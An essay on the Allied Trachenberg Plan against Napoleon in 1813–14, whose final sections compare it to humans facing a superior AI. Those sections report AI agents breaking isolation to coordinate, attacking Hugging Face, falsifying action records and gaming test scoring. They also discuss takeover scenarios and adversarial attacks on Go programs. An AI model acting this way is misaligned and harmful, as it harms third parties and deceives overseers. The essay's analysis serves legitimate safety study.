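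Even so, Napoleon escaped with a large part of his army. Gyulai had too few men to close the road at Lindenau, and on the 18th Bertrand pushed past him and opened the way west. Schwarzenberg's first orders for the 16th would have put 73,000 men on that side, but at the risk of a disaster in the south. Changing them made it easier for the Allies to survive the first day, but also for Napoleon to escape. By the 18th, though, the Allies had well over 300,000 men and could have spared more for Lindenau. Schwarzenberg had ordered his generals on the 13th to cut off Napoleon's retreat, and by that standard the battle was only partly a success.

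The pursuit was weak too. Sked writes that Blücher thought he could have caught Napoleon, but that the Allied monarchs changed his orders. Müffling, Blücher's quartermaster-general, said that the army had no desire to chase the French, which is plausible because the men had been marching since August. At the end of October a Bavarian and Austrian army tried to block Napoleon's retreat at Hanau, near Frankfurt, but he defeated it and crossed the Rhine.

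After Leipzig, Napoleon had lost Germany, and the next campaign would be in France. Theatrum Belli argues that the battle was not really decisive, because it took more than five months of further fighting to make him give up his throne. This is right in the strict sense of the word "decisive".

### The same rules in France

Blücher, Gneisenau, Schwarzenberg and Radetzky all wanted to cross the Rhine at once. Francis and Frederick William opposed it. Radetzky persuaded Francis, but Frederick William still thought the Allies risked losing everything they had won.

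In 1814 the Allies had two main armies instead of three, since Bernadotte did not cross the Rhine and Bülow was fighting in the Netherlands. They drew up the same basic rules as in 1813. Around the beginning of February, after the first battles in France, a council of war sent Schwarzenberg along the Seine and Blücher along the Marne. Neither was to let Napoleon out of sight or fight a larger army. If he attacked one of them, the other was to advance quickly on Paris.

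Blücher soon neglected these precautions. He had about 40,000 men, strung out in separate corps, and hoped to reach Paris by himself. Gneisenau later admitted that he had agreed to break off communications with the main army, and Radetzky complained that he no longer knew what Blücher intended. In mid-February Napoleon beat the corps one after another at Champaubert, Montmirail and Vauchamps. Blücher lost 15,000 men, more than a third of his force.

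The Allied monarchs panicked and asked Napoleon for a ceasefire. He pretended to consider it, but used his victories to demand better peace terms.

The Prussian historian Treitschke blamed Schwarzenberg, whose slow march had opened a gap between the armies. He wrote that Francis had secretly ordered Schwarzenberg to stand still, but added in a footnote that no such order existed. Sked defends Schwarzenberg, who had the three monarchs with him, was short of food, and had sent about half his troops south against another French army.

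Sked is right that the worst mistakes were Blücher's. He scattered his corps, which allowed Napoleon to defeat one part of his army at a time, as the plan was meant to prevent. But Blücher was also relying on Schwarzenberg's army to threaten Paris while Napoleon was busy fighting him, and Schwarzenberg moved too slowly to do that. The allies also found it harder to keep track of Napoleon in France than in Germany. Müffling found that French civilians liked the money he offered for information, but were too afraid of Napoleon to be much use as spies.

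In March the Army of Silesia made the opposite mistake and was too cautious. Reinforcements had brought it to over 100,000 men, and it held a strong position at Laon when Napoleon attacked on the 9th. Blücher fell ill during the battle, and Gneisenau took over. The rules allowed the Allies to fight when they were clearly stronger, but a French prisoner lied to Gneisenau about the size of Napoleon's army and convinced him that they no longer were. He called back the four corps that were pursuing the French.

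### The march on Paris

Around 20 March Schwarzenberg finally fought Napoleon at Arcis-sur-Aube, south-east of Paris. Napoleon had thought the Austrians were retreating, and he withdrew when he realised how many men he faced. He then marched east towards the frontier to threaten the Allies' supply lines and draw them away from Paris.

The Allies had done the same to Napoleon in 1813. In March 1814 they intercepted his letters and learned what he was doing. On 24 March Alexander, on Toll's advice, proposed to ignore him and march on Paris, and Schwarzenberg agreed. They sent some cavalry after Napoleon to make him think the whole army was following. Sked believes the Allies won the war more in spite of Alexander than because of him, but Alexander deserves much of the credit for this decision.

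The Allies could take the risk because they greatly outnumbered the French, had joined their two armies, and were marching on a city that Napoleon had to hold. On 25 March they defeated the troops in their way, and on 30 March they attacked Paris, which Marmont and Marshal Édouard Mortier defended for a day before the city surrendered. Napoleon hurried back as far as Fontainebleau, where he still had an army, but his marshals refused to go on fighting, and he abdicated in early April.

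## How much the plan contributed to Napoleon's defeat

Napoleon lost his throne less than eight months after the armistice ended. Historians have explained his defeat by the size of the Allied armies, the Trachenberg Plan, his own mistakes, the poor state of his army, and Russia's part in the war. Hardly anyone denies that all of these mattered. The dispute is mostly over which of them the Allies could have won without.

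### Allied numbers

The historian Tim Blanning, following Gunther Rothenberg, suggests that the Allies won because they had more men. Sked, who disagrees, says the Allies had 800,000 men in August and Napoleon had 600,000. By his figures, Allied combatants outnumbered Napoleon's by about 1.4 to one in August and 1.8 to one at Leipzig.

But these ratios cover different forces. The August figures cover the whole theatre, including troops who never came near the main armies, such as Davout's corps at Hamburg. The Leipzig figures cover only the men who reached that battlefield, so they leave out the two corps Napoleon had left at Dresden and the Allied troops watching them. An army can improve its ratio on a battlefield by wearing the enemy down, or just by bringing a larger share of its own men.

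A fairer comparison uses the whole theatre at both dates. By late September Napoleon had about 260,000 men. If reinforcements had merely kept the Allies at their August strength of 512,000 to 570,000, they would have outnumbered him across the theatre by between 1.7 and 2.2 to one, depending on the count and on whether his total includes Davout's troops. Napoleon then brought at least as large a share of his men to Leipzig as the Allies did. The Allies outnumbered him there mainly because he had lost so many men since August, and the size of the armies in August cannot explain those losses.

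Numbers are also a poor guide to who won each battle, unless one also knows where Napoleon was:

| Battle | Napoleon in command? | Allies per French soldier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Großbeeren | No | 1.8–2.1 | Allied victory |
| Katzbach | No | 1.1–1.6 | Allied victory |
| Hagelberg | No | 1.3 | Allied victory |
| Kulm, second day | No | about 3 | Allied victory |
| Dennewitz | No | 0.8–1.0, then 1.5–2.0 once Bernadotte arrived | Allied victory |
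| Dresden, afternoon of 26 August | Yes | 2.1 | French victory |
| Dresden, 27 August | Yes | 1.3 | French victory |
| Leipzig, 16 October | Yes | 1.05 | Draw |
| Leipzig, whole battle | Yes | 1.5–1.9 | Allied victory |

The Allies won at Hagelberg with about the same numerical advantage they had on the second day at Dresden, where they lost. We would expect this if the plan was right to treat Napoleon differently from his marshals. But the table contains few battles, and they differed in more than Napoleon's presence. At Dresden he had the Guard and a fortified city, while Girard had neither at Hagelberg.

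Sked objects to the argument from numbers because nobody knew the real totals, the Allies had copied Napoleon's organisation, intelligence was poor, diplomats still hoped for a settlement, and the Allied commanders quarrelled. Most of these points show only that the Allies found it hard to use their numbers. Sked himself calls the superiority that Austria brought "a fundamental if not the decisive factor", so his view is closer to Blanning's than he suggests.

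### The case for the plan

Sked argues that Radetzky's plan allowed the Allies to turn their numbers into victory and to drive Napoleon out of Germany and France in less than nine months, after he had been dominant for some fifteen years. He considers Gordon Craig the only other historian writing in English to have taken the Austrian side of the alliance seriously. Craig defended the strategy of attrition in a 1966 essay.

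Sked gives the plan credit for the whole result, including battles such as Hagelberg that had little to do with it, probably because of his wish to restore Austria's reputation. His best evidence is that Blücher did well in the autumn of 1813, when he mostly followed the plan's rules, and lost over a third of his force in February 1814, when he ignored them. The comparison is useful because Blücher had the same staff both times, although he had far fewer men in February.

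The plan might have deprived Napoleon of about 70,000 men at Leipzig. This rough estimate assumes that it caused the French losses on the Katzbach and at Dennewitz, which were 36,500 men on the lower figures, and half of the 60,000 to 70,000 losses that the known battles do not explain. If Napoleon had had those men at Leipzig, the Allies would have outnumbered him by 1.3 to one instead of 1.8 to one.

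The figure of one half is a guess, and Napoleon would have kept some of these men away from Leipzig. Still, 70,000 is more than twice as many as Bennigsen brought to the battle. If the guess is roughly right, the plan helped the Allies more at Leipzig than Bennigsen's army did, and his army was one of their largest reinforcements.

### The Prussian criticism

The Prussian critics thought the Allies could have won sooner by fighting. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian officer who later wrote *On War*, condemned the plan. Friederich called it defensive and a return to the warfare of the eighteenth century, when generals manoeuvred for advantage and avoided battle. He thought the Allied leaders had learned nothing from Napoleon, who won his wars by finding the enemy's weak point and destroying the enemy army there. He believed that because they had more men than Napoleon, they should have sought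 a "battle of annihilation" instead of waiting for hunger and marching to wear him down. Treitschke called the plan "lamentable" and "mean-spirited and antediluvian".

The complaint was also political. Friedrich Meinecke, another German historian, accepted that Austria brought the Allies welcome strength, but thought its presence partly paralysed their operations. On this view, the plan was cautious because Austria was half-hearted, and the other Allies had to accept that caution to get Austria's army.

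The critics could have pointed out that the August retreat wore out Blücher's militia, and that every extra week gave Napoleon another chance to beat one of the armies and the governments another chance to quarrel. But they could not fairly blame the plan for Schwarzenberg's slowness against Murat in October, because he was breaking its rules.

Sked replies that the plan worked, whereas attempts to beat Napoleon in a decisive battle never had. Carl von Plotho, who published a history of the campaigns soon after the war, thought the plan would be a model for all future coalition armies. Craig dismissed Clausewitz's criticism of Schwarzenberg as "biased and second-hand". Friederich himself admitted that he still had to explain how a system like this had produced such a stunning result against a master of war.

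Lanchester's square law clarifies what the two sides disagreed about. If each of Napoleon's soldiers was 1.5 times as effective as an Allied soldier, as in the earlier example, the Allies needed about 1.22 times his numbers to match his strength. If his presence was worth 40,000 men to an army of 120,000, as Wellington's remark implies, they needed 1.33 times his numbers. Historians' estimates of the Allied advantage in August range from 1.14 to 1.39, so a decisive battle then could have gone either way, even if all three Allied armies had reached it together. By 18 October the Allies had at least 1.5 times his numbers and could be much more confident of winning.

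However, the plan's success does not prove that it was the best one, because nobody tried the Prussian alternative. Dresden came closest to testing that alternative, but only one of the three armies fought there, and its generals managed the battle badly. The coalition also had some luck, such as the flood on the Katzbach and the bad road that helped to stop Napoleon above Teplitz.

A better argument for the plan is that the Allies could make serious mistakes under it and still stay in the war. After losing at Dresden, they had two other armies, both of which had won battles that week. The Prussian strategy of bringing all three together in August might have ended the war in a month. But if the combined army had lost, the Allies would have had little left to stop Napoleon with and no treaty to hold Austria to the alliance, and the coalition might have collapsed.

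### Napoleon's mistakes

Sked thinks Napoleon's worst mistake was political. Napoleon believed that the French would never accept him as a ruler in peacetime, and that he needed victories to keep his throne, while other monarchs could survive defeat. At Dresden in June he told Metternich that he would rather die than give up a handful of soil. Metternich, a former ambassador in Paris, thought the French were tired of war and would have thanked Napoleon for making peace.

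If Metternich was right, Napoleon could have kept Austria neutral by giving up some territory, and would then have faced roughly the same enemies he had beaten in the spring. His refusal was probably a bigger mistake than any he made in the field, because it gave the Allies the Army of Bohemia. The armistice gave the Austrians time to train that army, and Napoleon later called agreeing to it "the dumbest decision of my life".

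Napoleon's military mistakes included repeatedly marching on Berlin, choosing Oudinot, Ney and Macdonald to command armies, and wasting a day at Leipzig on 17 October. Leggiere blames the marches on Berlin for much of the defeat. The plan did not cause any of these mistakes, but it made some of them more damaging. In an earlier war, Napoleon could have sent a weak marshal against a secondary target and made up for it by destroying the main enemy army himself. In 1813 the armies he pursued usually retreated, so he had few victories to offset his marshals' defeats.

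### The loss of the old army and Russia's part

Much of Napoleon's trouble in 1813 began with his losses in Russia. Leggiere notes that Davout's corps had over 66,000 men in June 1812 and barely 2,300 six months later. Of the 50,000 men in the Imperial Guard, 500 were still fit for service. Four of the main corps had shrunk from a total of more than 125,000 men to 6,400, who went to garrison Spandau and the fortresses on the Oder. Napoleon therefore had very few experienced soldiers to train his recruits in the spring, and some of those were in garrisons.

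Dominic Lieven, a historian of Russia, stresses Napoleon's loss of horses, which he calls "a blow that was to prove fatal" in a passage that Sked quotes. When the spring campaign began, 17,000 of Napoleon's cavalrymen had no horses. Lieven thinks this shortage deprived Napoleon of a decisive victory in the spring and was a key reason for the armistice.

Napoleon's shortage of cavalry explains the spring campaign better than the autumn one, when he had enough to overwhelm the Austrian left at Dresden. But he still had too few horsemen for pursuit, which is probably part of why the plan worked as well as it did. Blücher might not have got away from the Bober so easily against the French army of 1806.

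The Russians also did much of the fighting in 1813, especially in Blücher's army, and without Russia there would have been no coalition for Austria to join. Russia drafted about a million men between 1812 and 1814 and put more than two-thirds of them into the regular army, according to Lieven's figures, cited in *Butcher's Bills* (Hickman, 2023).

But Napoleon's losses in Russia were not enough to defeat him, since he still won at Lützen and Bautzen in May. The main changes between then and his defeat in October were Austria's entry into the war, the growth of the Prussian army, and the plan.

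### Attempts to measure Napoleon's skill

The case for avoiding Napoleon depends on how much better he was than his marshals. Several researchers have tried to measure his skill from the results of battles.

Ethan Arsht, a data analyst, ranked generals using a baseball statistic called Wins Above Replacement, which estimates how many more games a team wins with a given player than with an ordinary substitute. We Are The Mighty reports that he collected 3,580 battles and 6,619 generals from Wikipedia. Each general gains points for victories and loses them for defeats, adjusted for the size of his army. Napoleon came first with 16.7 points and Julius Caesar second with 7.4. According to a passage quoted in Big Board Gaming's *Best General?*, Napoleon won 38 of 43 battles, 17 of them against the odds, and was at a disadvantage in all five of his defeats.

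Joseph (2019), in *Choice of metric*, uses this ranking to show how the choice of measure can change the answer. A total favours generals who fought often, and Napoleon fought more battles than anyone else on the list. According to InsideHook's *The Greatest Tactical General in History by the Numbers*, Arsht himself warned that the Wikipedia data can be inconsistent.

Napoleon's victories could just have been luck. In *Theory of aces*, Simkin and Roychowdhury retell an exchange in which General Groves told the physicist Enrico Fermi that a general who had won five battles in a row might safely be called great. Fermi replied that if every battle were a coin toss, one general in 32 would do this by chance. Simkin and Roychowdhury conclude that the top fighter pilots of the First World War owed their scores mostly to luck.

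Napoleon's record is too long to be explained by luck. The chance of winning at least 38 of 43 coin tosses is about one in eight million. Even if all 6,619 generals in Arsht's data had fought 43 battles each, the chance that any of them would have done so well by luck is less than one in a thousand. But this only shows that Napoleon's odds in battle were better than even. He often had the better army and could often choose when to fight, which improved his odds.

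Statisticians have tried to separate these advantages. Lotzin (2013), in *The emperor on the battlefield*, used contest success functions, formulas from economics that turn the two sides' strengths into a probability of winning. One version uses the ratio of the armies' strengths and another uses the difference. Hickman reports that Lotzin studied 158 major battles and found that Napoleon's presence doubled the French odds of winning for every 17,000 French soldiers there. By that estimate, his presence would multiply the odds by more than 100 for an army of 120,000, which is hard to believe. The estimate may be reasonable for smaller armies, but it should not be applied to the huge ones of 1813.

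Hickman used many more battles. He took 945 engagements between 1792 and 1815, including skirmishes and sieges, from a reference book by Digby Smith, and counted each as a French victory, a draw or a defeat. He then used ordered logit regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of a better result while holding the others constant:

| Factor | Coefficient | Effect on the odds of a better French result |
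|---|---|---|
| Napoleon in command | 1.61 | About 5 times as high |
| Ratio of numbers rises by one, for example from 1:1 to 2:1 | 0.26 | About 1.3 times as high |
| One more national army takes part | −0.10 | About 10 percent lower |

At face value, Napoleon's presence had the same effect as raising the French advantage from 1:1 to more than 7:1. This probably reflects the method more than Napoleon's ability. The model treats an increase from 1:1 to 2:1 as equal to one from 9:1 to 10:1, and many of the French victories were very uneven. It also leaves out troop quality, so the Guard's contribution is counted as Napoleon's. Hickman himself says the model explains only about 6 percent of the variation in results.

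The study has other problems. Hickman defines his ratio in one place as French soldiers divided by enemy soldiers and in another as enemy soldiers divided by French, which would reverse his main finding. One of his tables gives an average ratio of 0.007 for draws, which must be a mistake, because it means the French had fewer than one man for every hundred enemies. He takes the result for national armies as a sign that coalitions wore France down battle by battle. But his count includes the Saxon, Polish and Italian troops on France's side, so the result may partly show that Napoleon's foreign soldiers fought less well.

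Studies also disagree about how much numbers matter in battle. According to Hickman, D. Willard studied 1,088 battles from 1618 to 1905 and found that the ratio of forces did not explain the results. Sean Clark studied 618 major battles from all of recorded history and found that the side with more troops usually won only in the twentieth century. In *On the Production of Victory*, Rotte and Schmidt (2002) treat success in battle as the product of material and non-material factors, with special attention to superior numbers, and dispute the emphasis that recent writers put on technology.

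More recently, *Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Sparse Historical Data* (2025) examines why Carthage lost to Rome despite Hannibal's brilliance, a question much like why Napoleon lost in 1813. It scores commanders out of ten, and gives Napoleon 9.5 for strategic brilliance, 9.7 for tactics and 9.0 for logistics. These scores are judgements made by people who already knew how the wars had ended, so the model cannot test them. The paper's probabilities inspire little confidence, because it puts the chance of a major war within 25 years of 1890 at exactly 100 percent, with no margin of error, and treats the outbreak of war in 1914 as confirmation.

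A more basic limit of all these measures is that they judge Napoleon only by the battles he commanded. Riley points out in *Napoleon as a General* that generalship also includes planning campaigns and managing a country's strategy. In a list of battles, Dresden counts as a win for Napoleon and the Katzbach as a loss for Macdonald, although Napoleon chose Macdonald and gave him his orders. The Trachenberg Plan was meant to beat Napoleon through defeats like Macdonald's, which do not appear on Napoleon's own record. The statistics therefore support the Allies' belief that he was unusually dangerous in person, but they cannot show how much the plan achieved by avoiding him.

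### The same numbers without the rule

If the Allies had started the autumn with the same three armies but no agreement about what to do when Napoleon attacked one of them, Blücher, who disliked retreating, might well have stood and fought on 22 August in the position he had prepared. Napoleon's army there was considerably larger than Blücher's, which had 100,000 men.

Blücher would probably have lost. If he had lost between a sixth and a fifth of his men, as the Allies did at Dresden, he would have been short another 17,000 to 22,000 men and unable to beat Macdonald four days later. The Allies would then have lost in Silesia before losing at Dresden. Austria had made peace after Austerlitz and again after Wagram, and it might have done so a third time.

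But the Allies would not necessarily have lost the war. Most of Blücher's men would have escaped, Bennigsen was on his way, and the Army of the North would still have beaten Oudinot. If the coalition had held together, its greater numbers would eventually have decided the war. Blücher might also have retreated without any rule, as Barclay had in 1812, but he could not have counted on Schwarzenberg advancing at the same time. The rule probably helped the Allies most in the first three weeks, when the coalition was most likely to break up.

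### The same rule without Austria

If Russia, Prussia and Sweden had agreed on the same rule but Austria had stayed neutral, the Allies would have been without the 127,000 Austrians in the Army of Bohemia. In August they would have had between 385,000 and 443,000 men against Napoleon's 410,000 to 450,000, so they would have had no clear advantage and might have been outnumbered.

The Allies would also have lost the use of Bohemia. The Russians and Prussians who marched there in August would have had to stay in Silesia or go north, and no Allied army could have come over the mountains to threaten Dresden. Napoleon could have pursued Blücher for much longer without worrying about his base, and could have used the corps of St Cyr and Vandamme elsewhere. The Army of the North could still have advanced on his communications, but it would have had to cross the Elbe first, and Bernadotte was slow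 to cross even after two victories.

Without Austria, the rule might still have saved the Allies from a decisive defeat. They could have retreated into Poland, as the Russians were ready to do after Bautzen, and hoped to wear Napoleon down as Russia had in 1812. But Prussia would have lost most of its territory, and its king might have made peace. The Allies probably could not have driven Napoleon out of Germany in 1813 this way. With Austria but without the rule, they would have had a reasonable chance of doing so, but at much greater risk than with both.

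## What the case suggests about people facing a stronger AI

In 1813 the Allies defeated Napoleon, a better strategist than any of their generals, after working out the limits of his advantage. People might be able to deal similarly with an AI that plans better than they do, by refusing to compete where it is strongest and using their greater numbers and resources elsewhere.

This argument holds only if the AI's advantage has limits, people can find those limits, and they will cooperate long enough to exploit them. They do not have to become as clever as the AI or win every encounter with it.

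### Conquerors in the AI debate

*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay from January 2026, uses Napoleon as a warning. It groups him with Genghis Khan, Julius Caesar and others as strategists whom their contemporaries could hardly match, and says that "only an enormous external coalition could finally dislodge him". That is true, but it also means that a coalition did dislodge him.

Other conquests offer a stronger warning than Napoleon's defeat. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) argued that an AI could take over the world without having more power than everyone else combined. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and brought down the Aztec Empire, though his advantages in technology and cunning were not overwhelming. Kokotajlo cautioned that he was not a historian and that such cases prove nothing about AI.

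Cortés won largely because peoples who resented Aztec rule joined him, whereas Napoleon's allies were leaving him in 1813. The two cases suggest that a stronger party with few resources is most dangerous when it can recruit some of its opponents.

The argument closest to the one from 1813 is in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Weisiger, 2025), which does not mention Napoleon. Weisiger, a political scientist, argues that opponents in war learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence would often lose. He also expects a new military AI to have blind spots that a motivated enemy could exploit. But he is writing about governments that use a powerful AI to fight other governments. Much of his reassurance comes from nuclear deterrence, which may not work on an AI that has no cities to lose.

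### Chess with a piece missing

Chess players have long evened out unequal games by giving odds, which means the stronger player starts without a piece. These games can show how much extra material a weaker player needs. Erik Hoel applies the idea to AI in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, pointing out that even an AI a hundred times smarter than a human would lose if it had only a king and pawns.

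Robert Miles compared people fighting a superior AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal responded by playing the chess engine Stockfish with some of its pieces removed. On the Elo scale, a measure of chess strength, titotal was at about 1100 and Stockfish at about 3550. With equal pieces, titotal's calculated chance of winning was one in 1.3 million. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. When it was missing only a rook, titotal needed about 50 games to win one.

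titotal's method was to avoid bad mistakes and exchange pieces whenever possible. By the usual point values, a player who is a queen up starts with 39 points against 30, an advantage of 30 percent. If both sides then lose all their bishops and knights, the score is 27 to 18, an advantage of 50 percent. Attrition helped the Allies in the same way, since equal losses hurt the smaller army more.

However, Stockfish was not designed to play from so far behind. It picks moves as if its opponent will find the best replies, so it misses many chances to trick a weaker player. A reader commenting under *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* says that an engine trained to play without its queen against strong but fallible humans easily beats players of titotal's level.

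That engine is a version of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program whose developers have worked extensively on odds games. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Fine-tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024), no engine had yet won an official match against a grandmaster after starting without a knight, with 15 minutes per player and ten extra seconds per move. The best result, by another engine, was three wins, eight draws and ten losses. A network trained specially for knight odds then played an unofficial match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman under the same time limits and won 14 games, drew two and lost two.

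Since then, grandmasters have needed larger handicaps, especially in fast games. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Hikaru Nakamura lost to Leela 14–2 at knight odds and 9.5–4.5 at rook odds. In 2026 the developers offered a prize to the first strong player to beat Leela over 30 fast games when it gave up its queen in return for a knight. Several grandmasters tried, and only Jeffery Xiong finished ahead, by 20 to 14, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

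Humans do much better with more time. In January 2025 the grandmaster Joel Benjamin played Leela eight slow games at knight odds. According to a message quoted in Blass's *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), he led 4–3 with one game left, so he could not lose the match. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) finds that, at rook odds, playing slow games instead of fast ones is worth about 600 Elo points to the humans. Even so, Leela won 18 of the slow rook-odds games at Jerusalem, drew eight and lost five, mostly against players well below grandmaster level, and nobody beat it with an accuracy score below 97 percent.

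Chess therefore supports the claim that enough material can make up for a large difference in skill. But the amount needed has grown quickly, and an amateur who tested one engine could badly misjudge how much they need against the next. titotal also admits that the real world has secrets, new technology and betrayal, all of which favour the more intelligent side.

### A blind spot in Go programs

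The board game Go provides better evidence that a weaker player can win by knowing where a stronger one fails. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, which plays far better than any human. Their program won over 97 percent of its games, though not by playing Go well. In its best-known attack, it gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then surrounds the group. KataGo does not react to the threat until it is too late.

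Human experts learned the method and beat KataGo without a computer's help. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs that the attacker had never played. Like the Allied generals, the human players were still less skilled than their opponent overall, but they had learned to steer the game towards something it did badly.

KataGo's developer tried to fix the weakness by training the program on examples of the attack. This made the attack harder but did not stop it. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker still won 65 percent of its games against KataGo's December 2023 version. The developer added more examples, but another attacker won 56 percent of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched much more deeply before each move.

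The Go program KataGo is good evidence that a system can be superhuman on average and still have a serious, lasting flaw. But finding the flaw took another computer program, which practised against copies of KataGo that did not learn from the games. The Allies could not rehearse against Napoleon, but people could rehearse against an AI if they had a copy of it and enough time before any conflict. Even then, a more capable system might behave differently if it noticed it was being tested.

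### A Napoleon in every army

The Trachenberg Plan worked because Napoleon could be in only one place and his marshals were worse generals than he was. An AI developer can run many equally capable copies of the same system. If Napoleon had commanded every French army in 1813, the plan would have required all three Allied commanders to retreat, leaving nobody to advance. The Allies would have had to rely on their numbers alone.

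An incident in July 2026 suggests that copies of an AI can work together, which makes them much more useful. OpenAI was testing thousands of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, on computer security problems, and the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. Two members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one member of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, investigated the incident. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

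The agents organised themselves far faster than the Allies did. More than 50 of them found the shared message board within hours and exchanged over a thousand messages, while a courier from Schwarzenberg needed about five days to reach Bernadotte. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others divided theirs further. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own task, because the results might help the rest. Bernadotte was less willing to make sacrifices for his allies, since he wanted to save his Swedish troops for Norway. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group achieved things a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with a very long time to work.

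Like the Allies, the agents did not always coordinate well, and some of their disagreements turned into open conflict. Activity dropped sharply after many of the agents' runs ended, including those of all the main coordinators the investigators had identified. The attack had also produced little that the agents wanted, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop came from losing the coordinators. But if such groups do depend on a few members, people might be able to disrupt them by removing those members.

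The incident is weaker evidence about whether AI systems can outwit people, because the agents were mostly trying to fool their test's automatic scoring, and many had tasks they could not complete honestly.

The case weakens one reassuring argument. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) writes that people become powerful by having the authority and trust to make many others work with them, and that cleverness alone does not give them this. Napoleon fits that description well, since he both ruled France and commanded its army. But an AI that can run a thousand cooperative copies of itself needs less authority over people to do a large job. Patel himself expects automated companies to outcompete human ones and doubts that a single AI will outthink everyone.

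### How long a weakness lasts

By 1813 the Allies had been fighting Napoleon for more than fifteen years. They knew how he moved, had copied his corps system, and had seen how badly some of his marshals did without him. What they had learned still held in October, three months after they agreed on the plan.

The weaknesses of AI systems can disappear much faster. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published ARC, a test made of coloured-grid puzzles that require working out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Most of the puzzles are easy for people, but OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, solved only about 5 percent. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 solved about 76 percent, or 88 percent with far more computing power.

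Anyone who decided in May 2024 that people could rely on being better at such puzzles would have had to reconsider by the end of the year. The Allies took about five weeks to agree on their plan and another three months to win with it. A coalition of governments would probably need longer today, and the weakness it planned to exploit might be gone before it acted.

KataGo is a counterexample, because its blind spot survived at least a year and a half of attempts to remove it. Tests like ARC measure how well a system usually does, which can improve quickly without any improvement in the situations it handles worst. Attacks like the one on KataGo target those situations. People may therefore always find some weaknesses in AI systems, but it would be risky to base a plan on any particular one without checking again that it still exists.

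### Splitting the coalition

Napoleon tried to divide the Allies and failed, both with his marches on Berlin and with his offer to Emperor Francis at Leipzig. He was not a gifted persuader in 1813, partly because he would give up so little. He never made a generous offer to one member, so it is unknown whether the alliance could have survived one.

An AI might be much better at this. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and were paid to prepare. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3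 points and the AI by about 13, relative to a control group that chatted about something unrelated. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human.

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters study the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could practise against it, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they used more facts, but their results did not clearly improve, whereas the Allies had benefited greatly from learning from Napoleon.

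But the AI did no better than the coached debaters when the researchers made it write replies of human length at human speed. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. Its advantage came largely from how much information it could deliver, and people can limit that wherever they control the conversation. Slow chess games similarly helped the grandmasters. The Allies also changed the pace of the war by retreating, which denied Napoleon the quick battles he needed.

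Changing a stranger's opinion about a policy for a few minutes, as in these experiments, is much easier than persuading a government to abandon its allies in a war, because governments have advisers, treaties and time to think. Weisiger doubts that any message could make leaders, soldiers or citizens act against their core interests, and thinks that people who suspected AI propaganda would resist it harder. That seems right about direct appeals to surrender. But the members of a coalition usually disagree about what their interests are, as Austria and Prussia did for most of 1813. An AI could make each of these existing disagreements a little worse by talking to all sides at once.

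### Numbers and time

The Allies had more men than Napoleon, and their advantage grew while they waited. People would start with a larger advantage over an AI that had just begun to act against them. titotal imagines the world's armed forces united against a system that still depends on humans for electricity and computers. Hoel compares such an AI to a player who starts a strategy game with one unit while the opponent's bases cover the map.

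Both writers assume that people would notice the threat early and agree on what to do about it. One of titotal's readers objected that a clever AI would not reveal itself until it was sure of winning. The Allies did not face this problem, because Napoleon had been openly at war with most of them for years. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents learned to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7 percent of the records they checked, all on a small scale. The agents seem to have been trying to deceive the automatic scorer rather than humans, but people who relied on those records would have been misled too.

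Waiting might also help the AI more than it helps people. Napoleon could not quickly replace trained soldiers and horses, so every week of marching weakened him. An AI could add copies of itself as fast as it could get more computers. To wear it down, people would have to target its computers and their power supply, which would become harder as the AI spread to more places.

### Defeats and room to retreat

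The Allies based their plan on lessons from a long series of defeats, which they could learn only because Napoleon had let them survive. Even during the autumn campaign, the Army of Bohemia lost at Dresden and was still able to fight again.

People have also had warnings about AI from which they could recover. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and might be the last. If she is right, the comparison with 1813 fails in an important way, because the first serious defeat might leave nobody able to use its lessons. Nobody can know this in advance. Smaller failures may continue for years, and people would learn something from each about how AI systems cooperate and where they go wrong.

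An army that refuses battle also needs room to retreat. Blücher had room in Silesia, but Bernadotte had very little in front of Berlin. For people facing an AI, retreating might mean disconnecting important systems from it or making certain decisions without its advice. Weisiger notes that an AI cannot reliably reach a computer physically cut off from every network.

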